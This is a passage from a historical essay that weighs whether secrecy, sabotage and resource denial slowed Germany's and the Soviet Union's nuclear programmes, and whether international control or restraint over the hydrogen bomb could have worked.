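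On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart says this paper prompted the letters that Georg Joos and Paul Harteck sent to the German authorities that month, and George Thomson's warning to the British government. He concludes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". That seems too strong, because little came of the German letters. Hahn's discovery was already in print and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves, so a successful pact would probably have delayed them by months. Britain would have lost less time, since its laboratories would have received the manuscripts.

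### Voluntary censorship

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after the war began, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to act, and suggested paying young physicists who held back publications they needed for their careers. At one of the committee's rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral told him that the scientists might censor themselves.

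Physicists began by withholding papers one at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations, which showed that a reactor would probably work. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, decided to keep it secret. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay publication.

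Two weeks later, the 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* revealed much of Turner's idea in a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that it turned into element 93 and then into a very long-lived element 94. According to Weart, they had not connected their work with fission. But the theory of fission was already in print, and Popp and colleagues point out that anyone who knew it could have inferred that element 94 would behave much like uranium-235. The letter also corrected Weizsäcker's idea of using element 93 in a bomb.

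The leak did Germany little good, because the Germans had no suitable cyclotron to make a sample of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's group in California made one, and by late May 1941 had shown that plutonium-239 splits even more readily than uranium-235. Their article on the first sample, written in January 1941, was not published until 1946. In 1942, German officials therefore had only a prediction about plutonium, without the measurement that American officials had.

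The McMillan-Abelson letter drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already proposing a voluntary scheme to journal editors. Editors would send fission papers to his committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. The committee expected to publish these later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, without any government involvement.

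### Bothe and the graphite

Historians long treated the carbon figure that Pegram kept secret as the great success of this censorship. In Weart's account, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, gave up graphite as a moderator and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing the American figure could have corrected this mistake, and the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Heisenberg blamed the error on Walther Bothe, who made the measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941, and said Bothe had left air between the graphite bricks.

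Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and simulated the experiment. Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen had built a sphere of the purest German graphite, 110 centimetres across, with a neutron source at its centre, and lowered it into water. They measured how far slow neutrons typically drifted through the graphite before it absorbed them. Theory predicted 61 centimetres for pure carbon, and they found 36. The absorption follows from the formula

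σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of carbon atoms per cubic centimetre, σₛ measures how readily each atom scatters neutrons, and *L* is the drift distance. Since *L* is squared, the shorter distance meant that the graphite absorbed about three times as many neutrons as expected. Bothe's result was 9.2 millibarns, a unit of target area that physicists use for the chance of a nuclear reaction.

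Bothe then had to decide whether the carbon or its impurities were responsible for the excess absorption. He burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. If impurities had caused the whole excess, the ash should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons passing through it, but it absorbed 7%. Bothe concluded that carbon itself had an absorption cross-section of 7.5 millibarns and was hardly usable as a moderator, however pure. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8 millibarns.

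The main impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Much of it had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, and chemists did not work out how it escaped until the 1950s. Bothe also assumed a scattering value of 4 barns instead of the true value of about 4.9, which made his absorption figures about a fifth too high. Fermi used nearly the same value and made the same error. Park and colleagues calculated that even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption, so air gaps were not the problem.

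Popp and colleagues overstate the case when they call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct". It was roughly right for the graphite he tested, which absorbed about 7.7 millibarns, but far too high for carbon itself, which absorbs about 3.2. The practical question is whether Germany had better graphite. The table gives Park and colleagues' corrected figures, with all impurities expressed as the amount of boron that would have the same effect.

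| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Boron equivalent (parts per million by weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, early grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| US Graphite | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer Carbon | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, grade made for Fermi's reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. In the same month as Bothe's experiment, Fermi burned some graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected in the ash. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had tested the graphite for him, dismissed the idea. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visiting the Speer company in Pennsylvania learned that coke from a nearby oil refinery was unusually pure. In May 1942 an experimental pile using Speer graphite reached a reproduction factor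 of 0.995, just short of a self-sustaining reaction. Impurities in the Siemens graphite absorbed more than three times as many neutrons as those in Speer's. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and later turned to coke made from coal.

Publishing the American carbon figure might still have helped Germany. Popp and colleagues date the German army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, but they also say the choice was based on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later. Bothe was still recommending further work on carbon in June 1940, so the question was evidently still open. An American figure of 3 millibarns that summer would have matched Heisenberg's prediction and given Bothe a strong reason to suspect impurities.

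But Wilhelm Hanle also told the army, in April 1941, that boron could explain Bothe's result. The army's February 1942 review mentioned the boron but still dismissed graphite, on the grounds that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly. Army Ordnance distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, so Germany's own secrecy may have done as much harm here as America's.

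Germany may have been able to make better graphite. A former Siemens manager said in 1947 that it could have, though Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of hotter furnaces, which remove metals but not boron. Hanle and Joos had found that carbon made from some sugars was almost free of boron. Fermi's first reactor used about 350 tons of graphite, and making that much carbon would have taken at least 830 tons of sugar, which a determined government could have found. Nobody tried to turn sugar into dense graphite on that scale. Koester (1980), in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, even calculated that a reactor using Bothe's graphite was possible, though Park and colleagues think it would have been impractically large.

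Secrecy therefore played a small part in Germany's failure with graphite. It kept a useful hint from German scientists, but they soon got a similar one from a colleague and did not act on it. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum is a better candidate for the most important secret. If Popp and colleagues are right that the lack of a German equivalent was the most important obstacle to a German bomb, publishing the memorandum would have been much more dangerous than publishing a figure for carbon.

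### What Flerov noticed

Secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the research it was meant to hide. In 1940 Georgy Flerov had helped to discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. By early 1942 he was in the armed forces, and the German invasion had stalled Soviet fission research. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, describes how Flerov looked through recent American, British and German physics journals, found nothing about fission, and concluded that scientists in those countries were working on it secretly. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, warning that if the West built a bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work.

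It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it might have played some role. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, which the Wilson Center attributes to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports about the British and American work. Because spies were already reporting, the missing papers were probably not decisive. Germany had made a similar mistake in 1939, when it stopped selling Czech uranium and gave Einstein one of his reasons for writing to Roosevelt. The gap in the American journals does not seem to have alarmed the German physicists, who still believed they were ahead.

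### Heavy water and uranium ore

The Allies began to deny Germany heavy water before Germany invaded Norway. In March 1940 a French mission removed the Norwegian plant's whole stock of about 185 kilograms, roughly a year and a half of output at the plant's rate of 10 kilograms a month. Joliot's colleagues took it to England when France fell. Heisenberg and Döpel's successful experiment in Leipzig in spring 1942 needed only about 140 kilograms. With the Norwegian stock they could have tried it much sooner, if they had also had the uranium.

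The National Archives in London recounts that the Germans raised heavy water production at Vemork to about four kilograms a day by the end of 1941, and that in July 1942 the British decided that destroying the stocks and the plant was of the highest importance. Germany lost 500 kilograms in the commando raid of February 1943, but Hydro, the plant's owner, says that production restarted within six months. On 16 November 1943 American bombers attacked, killing many people, and the Germans gave up making heavy water there. On 20 February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying the remaining heavy water towards Germany.

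The plant produced between about 83 kilograms of heavy water a month (Waltham's one ton a year) and 180 at its peak, so the 500 kilograms destroyed in the commando raid represented three to six months of production. With six months for repairs, the raid set the Germans back by an estimated nine months to a year. The bombing then stopped production for the last 17 months of the war. Together, the two attacks deprived Germany of an estimated 2.4 to 4.6 tons, not counting what went down with the ferry. Park, Glaser and colleagues (2024) put Germany's total wartime production at about 2 tons.

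That was enough to matter for a small reactor. The last German pile, at Haigerloch, held 1.5 tons of heavy water, and the physicists thought it needed to be 50% larger, which would have taken about 2.25 tons. Without the raids they would probably have had that much in 1943, though Heisenberg was still using his inferior design in 1944. The attacks may therefore have kept Germany from getting a reactor running before it surrendered.

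The raids on Norway's heavy water plant delayed a German research project, but they were not what kept Germany from getting a bomb. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* says the sabotage "may very well have prevented a German victory", but the reactor Germany was trying to build would have made almost no plutonium, and Germany had no plans for a larger one that could have supplied a bomb.

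The threat of sabotage may have mattered more than the damage. The German army's review of February 1942 describes preparations to expand Norwegian heavy water production to four or five tons a year. At that rate, Germany could have filled a reactor like CP-3 in 15 to 19 months, about half the time needed at the plant's peak output. Popp and colleagues write that the Germans dropped the idea of building a second stage in Norway because of the risk of sabotage.

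But Germany did not have to depend on Norway. According to the same review, new processes could produce many times the Norwegian output inside Germany. Grimnes (1995), in *The Allied heavy water operations at Rjukan*, asks why only one plant in the world made heavy water in any quantity if it was so important. Much of the answer is that there had been little demand for it. Once the Manhattan Project wanted it, the project's plants in Canada and the United States made about 30 tons between mid-1943 and the end of 1945, for a type of reactor that was only a sideline for the project. Denial succeeded against Germany partly because the German government was unwilling to pay for a substitute source.

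Buying uranium ore did even less to slow Germany, which already had hundreds of tons of captured Belgian oxide that its physicists never used. The richest ore came from the Belgian Congo. Edgar Sengier, the mining company's director, shipped more than a thousand tons of it to New York in 1940, and the US Army bought it in September 1942. In 1944 the American and British governments set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could. These purchases were essential to the Manhattan Project, though the trust mattered mostly for control of uranium after the war.

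### What the restrictions cost the Allies

Secrecy restricted the Allies' own scientists to some extent. Anderson held back his doctoral thesis when it was in proof, and Turner and Seaborg waited years for public credit. But Breit's committee circulated withheld papers among physicists working on fission, so the research continued. The raids on Norway killed people but did not slow the work at Chicago or Oak Ridge.

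The third premise is false for these restrictions, because they mainly burdened the rival. They also let the Allies keep building a bomb. Roosevelt's government funded the Manhattan Project while American journals withheld fission research and American bombers attacked the Norwegian plant. Anyone who cites the atomic bomb as an argument against secrecy or export controls is citing a race in which the winning side used both secrecy and denial.

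## What did being first bring, and could agreement have replaced the race?

No other country was seriously racing the United States to build the atomic bomb, and from July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Those four years bear on the last two premises of the restriction argument: that a rival's being first would have been disastrous, and that building the weapon ourselves would have prevented or offset the disaster. Nobody can observe what Germany would have done with a monopoly on atomic bombs, but the American monopoly is well documented, and Germany had a monopoly on nerve gas during the war.

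### The American monopoly

The American lead was much weaker than "monopoly" suggests. The table gives the stockpile figures from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a scholarly chapter on these years. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Bombs | Total force (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
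| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

From 1946 until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they could reach the Soviet Union only from bases abroad. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the teams together could ready two a day, so preparing that year's 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the strategic bomber force late in 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no bomber crew hit its target. Over 303 runs, half the bombs would have landed more than three kilometres from the target. In May 1949 a committee of the American military chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

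Stalin was cautious about expanding but conceded very little in Eastern Europe, where his army already stood. In August 1945 he dropped a request to occupy part of Japan after Truman refused. In 1946 he pulled his troops out of Iran, after missing the agreed deadline, and let a demand for control of the Turkish Straits lapse. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to control the bomb, describes how Truman's Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took a hard line with the Soviets until he realised late in 1945 that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful about war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that giving way would invite more pressure.

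In June 1948, as the Western powers prepared to create a West German state, the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the Western sectors of Berlin. The American nuclear monopoly did not deter the blockade, but it may have limited it. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. Yet Soviet officers left the air corridors to Berlin open and kept working at the joint centre that managed the flights, while food and coal still reached the Western sectors from the Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, having gained almost nothing.

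*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this restraint to the bomb, but says there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of an atomic attack in their decisions about Berlin. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s, the type of plane that bombed Hiroshima, to Europe as a warning, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. There is better evidence that Stalin feared the bomb in general. After Hiroshima he told his scientists that "the balance has been broken" and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger.

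The monopoly therefore probably helped protect Western Europe, and Holloway thinks it gave the Americans the confidence to sign the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. The monopoly did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe or stop Stalin from building a bomb.

### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which means dissuading a rival from acting, from compellence, which means making a rival change what it is already doing. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 that were meant to compel. Perkovich (2017), reviewing the book in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, reports that nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and states without nuclear weapons 32%. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%.

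Matthew Kroenig and two colleagues had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). They counted only threats made since 1945 and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts (20%) and other states in 16 of 69 (23%). Much of Sechser and Fuhrmann's gap therefore comes from threats made before anyone had the bomb.

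Kroenig's group argue that the success rate is the wrong measure because nuclear-armed states make far more threats. They count one threat for every 1,000 opportunities, against one for every 16,000 for other states. Multiplying these figures by the success rates gives one success in about 5,000 opportunities, against one in 69,000. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of threats, and the bomb is only one possible reason why nuclear-armed states make more of them. The United States and the Soviet Union made 24 of the 49 threats, and they would have been active great powers without the bomb. Kroenig's group reply that no nuclear-armed state threatened one with more warheads. But for most of the period no country had more warheads than the United States, so its record is weak evidence on this point.

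In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state backed a demand with a nuclear threat, and the threat plausibly worked in three. The only case from the years of the American nuclear monopoly is Truman's warning to Japan after Hiroshima. They class American signals during the Berlin blockade as deterrence. By their count, the United States never used a nuclear threat to demand that Stalin leave Eastern Europe, so his staying there does not prove that such a threat would have failed.

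Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for the failures also suggests that Hitler might have been an exception. They argue that a country making a nuclear demand usually has little at stake, can get what it wants with ordinary forces, and would face serious political consequences for using the bomb. In 1944 Hitler was fighting for his regime's survival, was losing with ordinary forces, and had few friendly countries left to alienate. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that threats might work under such conditions, which they consider extremely rare.

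### The weapon Hitler did not use

Germany was ahead of the Allies in nerve gas. The chemical company I.G. Farben developed tabun, which kills within minutes, in the 1930s, and the German military built a factory for a similar gas, sarin, in 1943. The Allies did not know about either. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), a repost of a press report, quotes a US Army textbook as saying that German attacks with these gases "might have altered the outcome of that conflict". Officers pleaded with Hitler to use sarin, according to Bangor Daily News (2017). He never did, although his regime murdered people on an enormous scale with another poison gas in the death camps.

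One explanation is that Hitler did not trust his lead in nerve gas. In May 1943 Albert Speer brought the I.G. Farben chemist Otto Ambros to see him. Ambros warned against mustard gas, because the Allies could make much more of it. According to HistoryNet, which draws on Speer's memoirs, Hitler then turned to tabun and said, "we have a monopoly in Germany". Ambros replied that the Allies probably knew about tabun too, since chemists had published on it decades earlier. He was wrong, but nobody in the room could have known that. In testimony at his Nuremberg trial, published by PHDN, Ambros added that the army's plan to expand tabun production lapsed within months and that the subject came up again when Speer summoned him in August 1944, though he had an obvious interest in appearing as a moderating influence.

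Others stress retaliation more broadly. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* recounts Hermann Göring's testimony at Nuremberg that the German army depended on horses, which an Allied gas attack would have crippled. The death camps are hard to reconcile with some writers' view that being gassed in 1918 put Hitler off using gas. Fear of retaliation seems the most likely reason, though much of the evidence comes from men explaining themselves after the war. Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons quoted by Hot Air, called the question "a real mystery", and the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict* describes historians' answers as speculative.

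This gives some support to defenders of the Manhattan Project. If fear of Allied gas restrained Hitler, an Allied atomic bomb might have restrained him too, as Frisch and Peierls hoped. But the Allies did not have to win a race in nerve gas to deter him. Their gas was weaker than his, and it helped that he overestimated what they had.

### Hitler with the only bombs

Neither case settles what Hitler would have done if only Germany had atomic bombs. The United States held its monopoly in peacetime, when its public was tired of war. Even so, several American generals, among them LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the decision not to attack partly to the small stockpile and the lack of information about targets. Hitler's decision not to use nerve gas is also a poor guide, because he thought the Allies could reply in kind. He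 would have had less to fear from using atomic bombs if he had known that the Allies had none.

The closest precedent is the United States in August 1945, the only country to have had a monopoly on atomic bombs during a war. It dropped two within 24 days of its first test. Speer believed that Hitler would have bombed England without hesitation, which is consistent with this. The fourth premise is true in the sense that a German bomb would probably have killed a great many people.

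It is less clear that Germany would have won. American planners judged in 1949 that bombing seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win, so one German bomb every 80 days, the output of a 100-megawatt reactor, would hardly have stopped the Red Army, though it might have driven Britain to negotiate. Germany would also have had to deliver the bombs, and by the summer of 1944 its bomber fleet was "a skeleton force", according to The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons*.

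The fifth premise is weaker, because the American bomb came too late to deter Hitler and could have helped only if the war with Germany had lasted longer.

### Did the fear of a German bomb start the arms race?

Walker argues that the United States would not have had a bomb in the summer of 1945 without the German project and the Allied fear of it. He finds it equally difficult to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without Hiroshima, so he argues that there would have been no nuclear arms race immediately after the war.

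The dates support him. Holloway agrees that fear of Germany drove the British and American projects, and describes the Soviet project as small before August 1945. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned the project into a crash programme. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, twenty months later than the government had planned but years earlier than the CIA thought probable.

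Spies helped the Soviet project a great deal. Soviet intelligence obtained the 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible, almost certainly from the British official John Cairncross, according to Holloway's research as reported in The New York Review of Books. Klaus Fuchs, the refugee physicist who had surveyed German journals with Peierls, passed on information from inside the Manhattan Project. The Americans also gave away some information in Smyth's official history, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition of the history mentioned the unexpected poisoning of the Hanford reactors. General Groves had the passage cut from the second, and Soviet officials noticed the cut when they compared the editions.

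The Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies. It had good physicists, and one historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. In 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, so espionage may have saved it only about two years. But we can't infer from this how long the Soviet Union would have taken with no American project to copy and no proof that a bomb worked. Stalin reportedly said in 1942 that such weapons would dominate the world, and he would probably have wanted one eventually. Without the Manhattan Project he would have started later, and his scientists would have had to find out for themselves which methods failed.

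Walker's counterfactual is therefore plausible as a claim about delay, and he goes no further. It is less useful as a guide to policy, because it assumes away a fear that was reasonable in 1940. By late 1944, when the evidence against a German bomb was strong, Soviet intelligence already knew about the Manhattan Project and the first Hanford reactor was running. Stopping then might still have spared Japan the bombings and avoided the shock that led to Stalin's crash programme. The argument against restriction includes only the danger of holding back, but racing was also dangerous, because Germany was not racing and the Allies' success gave the Soviet Union an urgent reason to start.

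### Proposals before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating on control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, he warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He said nothing specific about inspection or what would happen to existing plants. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea that September and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated. Stalin's spies had already penetrated the project, so telling him about the bomb would have given away less than they supposed.

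In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the refugee physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck report. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy or by buying up uranium, and expected other nations to catch up in three or four years. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

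The Franck group was at least partly right that bombing Japan would damage the trust needed for an agreement. Holloway writes that Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. But a demonstration in the desert would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked, and it is hard to believe that he would then have chosen not to build one.

### The plans of 1946

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in 1946 governments made detailed proposals. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, oversaw the first American plan. Oppenheimer led the experts who wrote most of it. They thought inspection alone could not stop a government from diverting material from power stations to bombs, so they proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous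 plant. The plants would be spread among countries so that no country would gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil.

Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch changed the plan and announced his version on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
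|---|---|---|---|
| Control of uranium and plants | An international authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants; private firms may mine and refine | Governments keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| Order of steps | Gradual handover; American bombs go last | The same, but starting with a survey of Soviet resources | All bombs destroyed within three months; controls later |
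| Violations | Openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country's own laws; the veto stays |

In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan ended there because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Inspection was the hardest obstacle to an agreement. Any system open enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet atomic plants were, and a shortage of targets was one reason an American attack was impractical. American generals were talking about such an attack, so Stalin had reason to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

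The two sides disagreed almost as badly over the order of steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own.

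Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, the issue that mattered least. If a major power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. Acheson and Wallace both made this point. Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

Each government also doubted the other's sincerity, with some justification. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviets were doing much the same.

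### Could Stalin have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better negotiators and a clearer process would probably not have helped, and that agreement would have required something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union willing to accept second place. They also warn that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is thinly documented.

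The available Soviet documents give little support to the view that an agreement could have prevented the arms race. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country appeared to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway, introducing these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that they do not show Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had started his crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

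Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The usual conclusion that Stalin made agreement impossible leaves out this half of the explanation. Nobody offered Stalin a plan that stopped American production at the start, so his refusal of a lopsided one is weaker evidence than it seems that he would have refused any plan. Still, he had started work on the bomb early and was hostile to foreign inspectors, so he very probably would have refused a fair plan too.

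However, the failure of these plans does not support the restriction argument. The United States kept making bombs throughout the negotiations, with no treaty to limit it, and still lost its monopoly after four years. An agreement might have slowed the Soviet Union or given it cover to cheat, but the events of 1946 cannot show which.

Agreement might have had its best chance if the bomb had come later. The historian Vladislav Zubok, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. He actually died in March 1953. If Walker is right that fear of Germany brought the bomb forward by years, the first negotiations over it might, without that fear, have taken place with a different Soviet leader and before either side had a stockpile to protect.

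## Would forgoing the hydrogen bomb have let the Soviet Union win?

In the autumn of 1949, President Truman faced the choice that the restriction argument describes. The Soviet Union was working on the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than existing weapons, and he had to decide whether the United States should build it too. Some of his advisers told him explicitly that holding back could leave Stalin as the only one to have it.

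The hydrogen bomb, which its supporters called the Super, relies on fusion, the joining of light nuclei, as well as fission. The fuel physicists had in mind was deuterium, the hydrogen in heavy water. Deuterium is cheap but fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so they expected to need an atomic bomb to ignite it. Adding more deuterium makes the bomb more powerful, with no natural upper limit. Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed the idea over lunch in early 1942 (Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*).

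The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, made the Super urgent. Five days later an American aircraft flying east of the Kamchatka peninsula collected radioactive air from the explosion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The US Navy had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1965. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, proposed a "quantum jump" in which the US would spend as much money and talent on the Super, if necessary, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Teller, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, and Senator Brien McMahon soon lobbied for the same thing.

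### What the scientists advised

The commissioners consulted their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which met under Robert Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October 1949. None of the eight members present would endorse a crash programme to build the Super, though they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing it within five years. They supported other work on nuclear weapons, and recommended studying new uranium and plutonium plants, speeding up work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, and testing a way of boosting atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel.

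Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States never build it. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that renouncing it would set an example that might limit the totality of war. They also argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from making one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, reprisals with "our large stock of atomic bombs" would be comparably effective.

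That last claim depends on how blast damage grows. The majority estimated that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. Blast spreads in three dimensions, so the damaged area grows as the two-thirds power of the energy, and 1,000 to the power of two-thirds is 100. A hundred atomic bombs, spread out, could therefore devastate about as much ground as the largest Super.

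By this measure, the 170 American atomic bombs of 1949 equaled fewer than two of the largest Supers. The majority's claim was therefore weak as a description of 1949 but much better as a forecast, because nobody could have a Super for several years and the atomic stockpile would keep growing in the meantime. Much of a Super's blast would also fall on the countryside around all but the largest cities.

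Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate minority annex that called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because outsiders could very probably detect a test. If a country broke its word, they believed the American stockpile of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

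The majority proposed self-restraint, while Fermi and Rabi wanted to seek a mutual agreement. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi had reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did. They also object to the usual picture of two fixed camps. Oppenheimer and Fermi had both favoured the Super during the war, opposed it late in 1945 and supported work on it again by 1947.

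### The argument reaches Truman

The commissioners split three to two against the Super, with Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth joining the chairman, David Lilienthal, in opposing it. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, his memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal (1949) argued that Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons, and that a bigger one would strengthen the illusion that they offered cheap security. Smyth pointed out that a decision not to proceed would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

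Strauss and Gordon Dean disagreed, although even they suggested first approaching Moscow secretly about controls and building the bomb if that failed. Dean warned that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November, Strauss (1949) likewise wrote that renouncing the Super "could very easily result in its unilateral possession by the Soviet Government". He argued that moral scruples would not restrain a "government of atheists", and that a Soviet project begun some years earlier might already be well along.

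The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, told the Secretary of Defense that a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. Some scientists who were unhappy about building the bomb agreed, including the chemist Harold Urey, whom Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes as saying "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race".

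McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought the Soviets might follow an American example, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason. The three officials took their recommendation to Truman in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said there was no choice. He announced that day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

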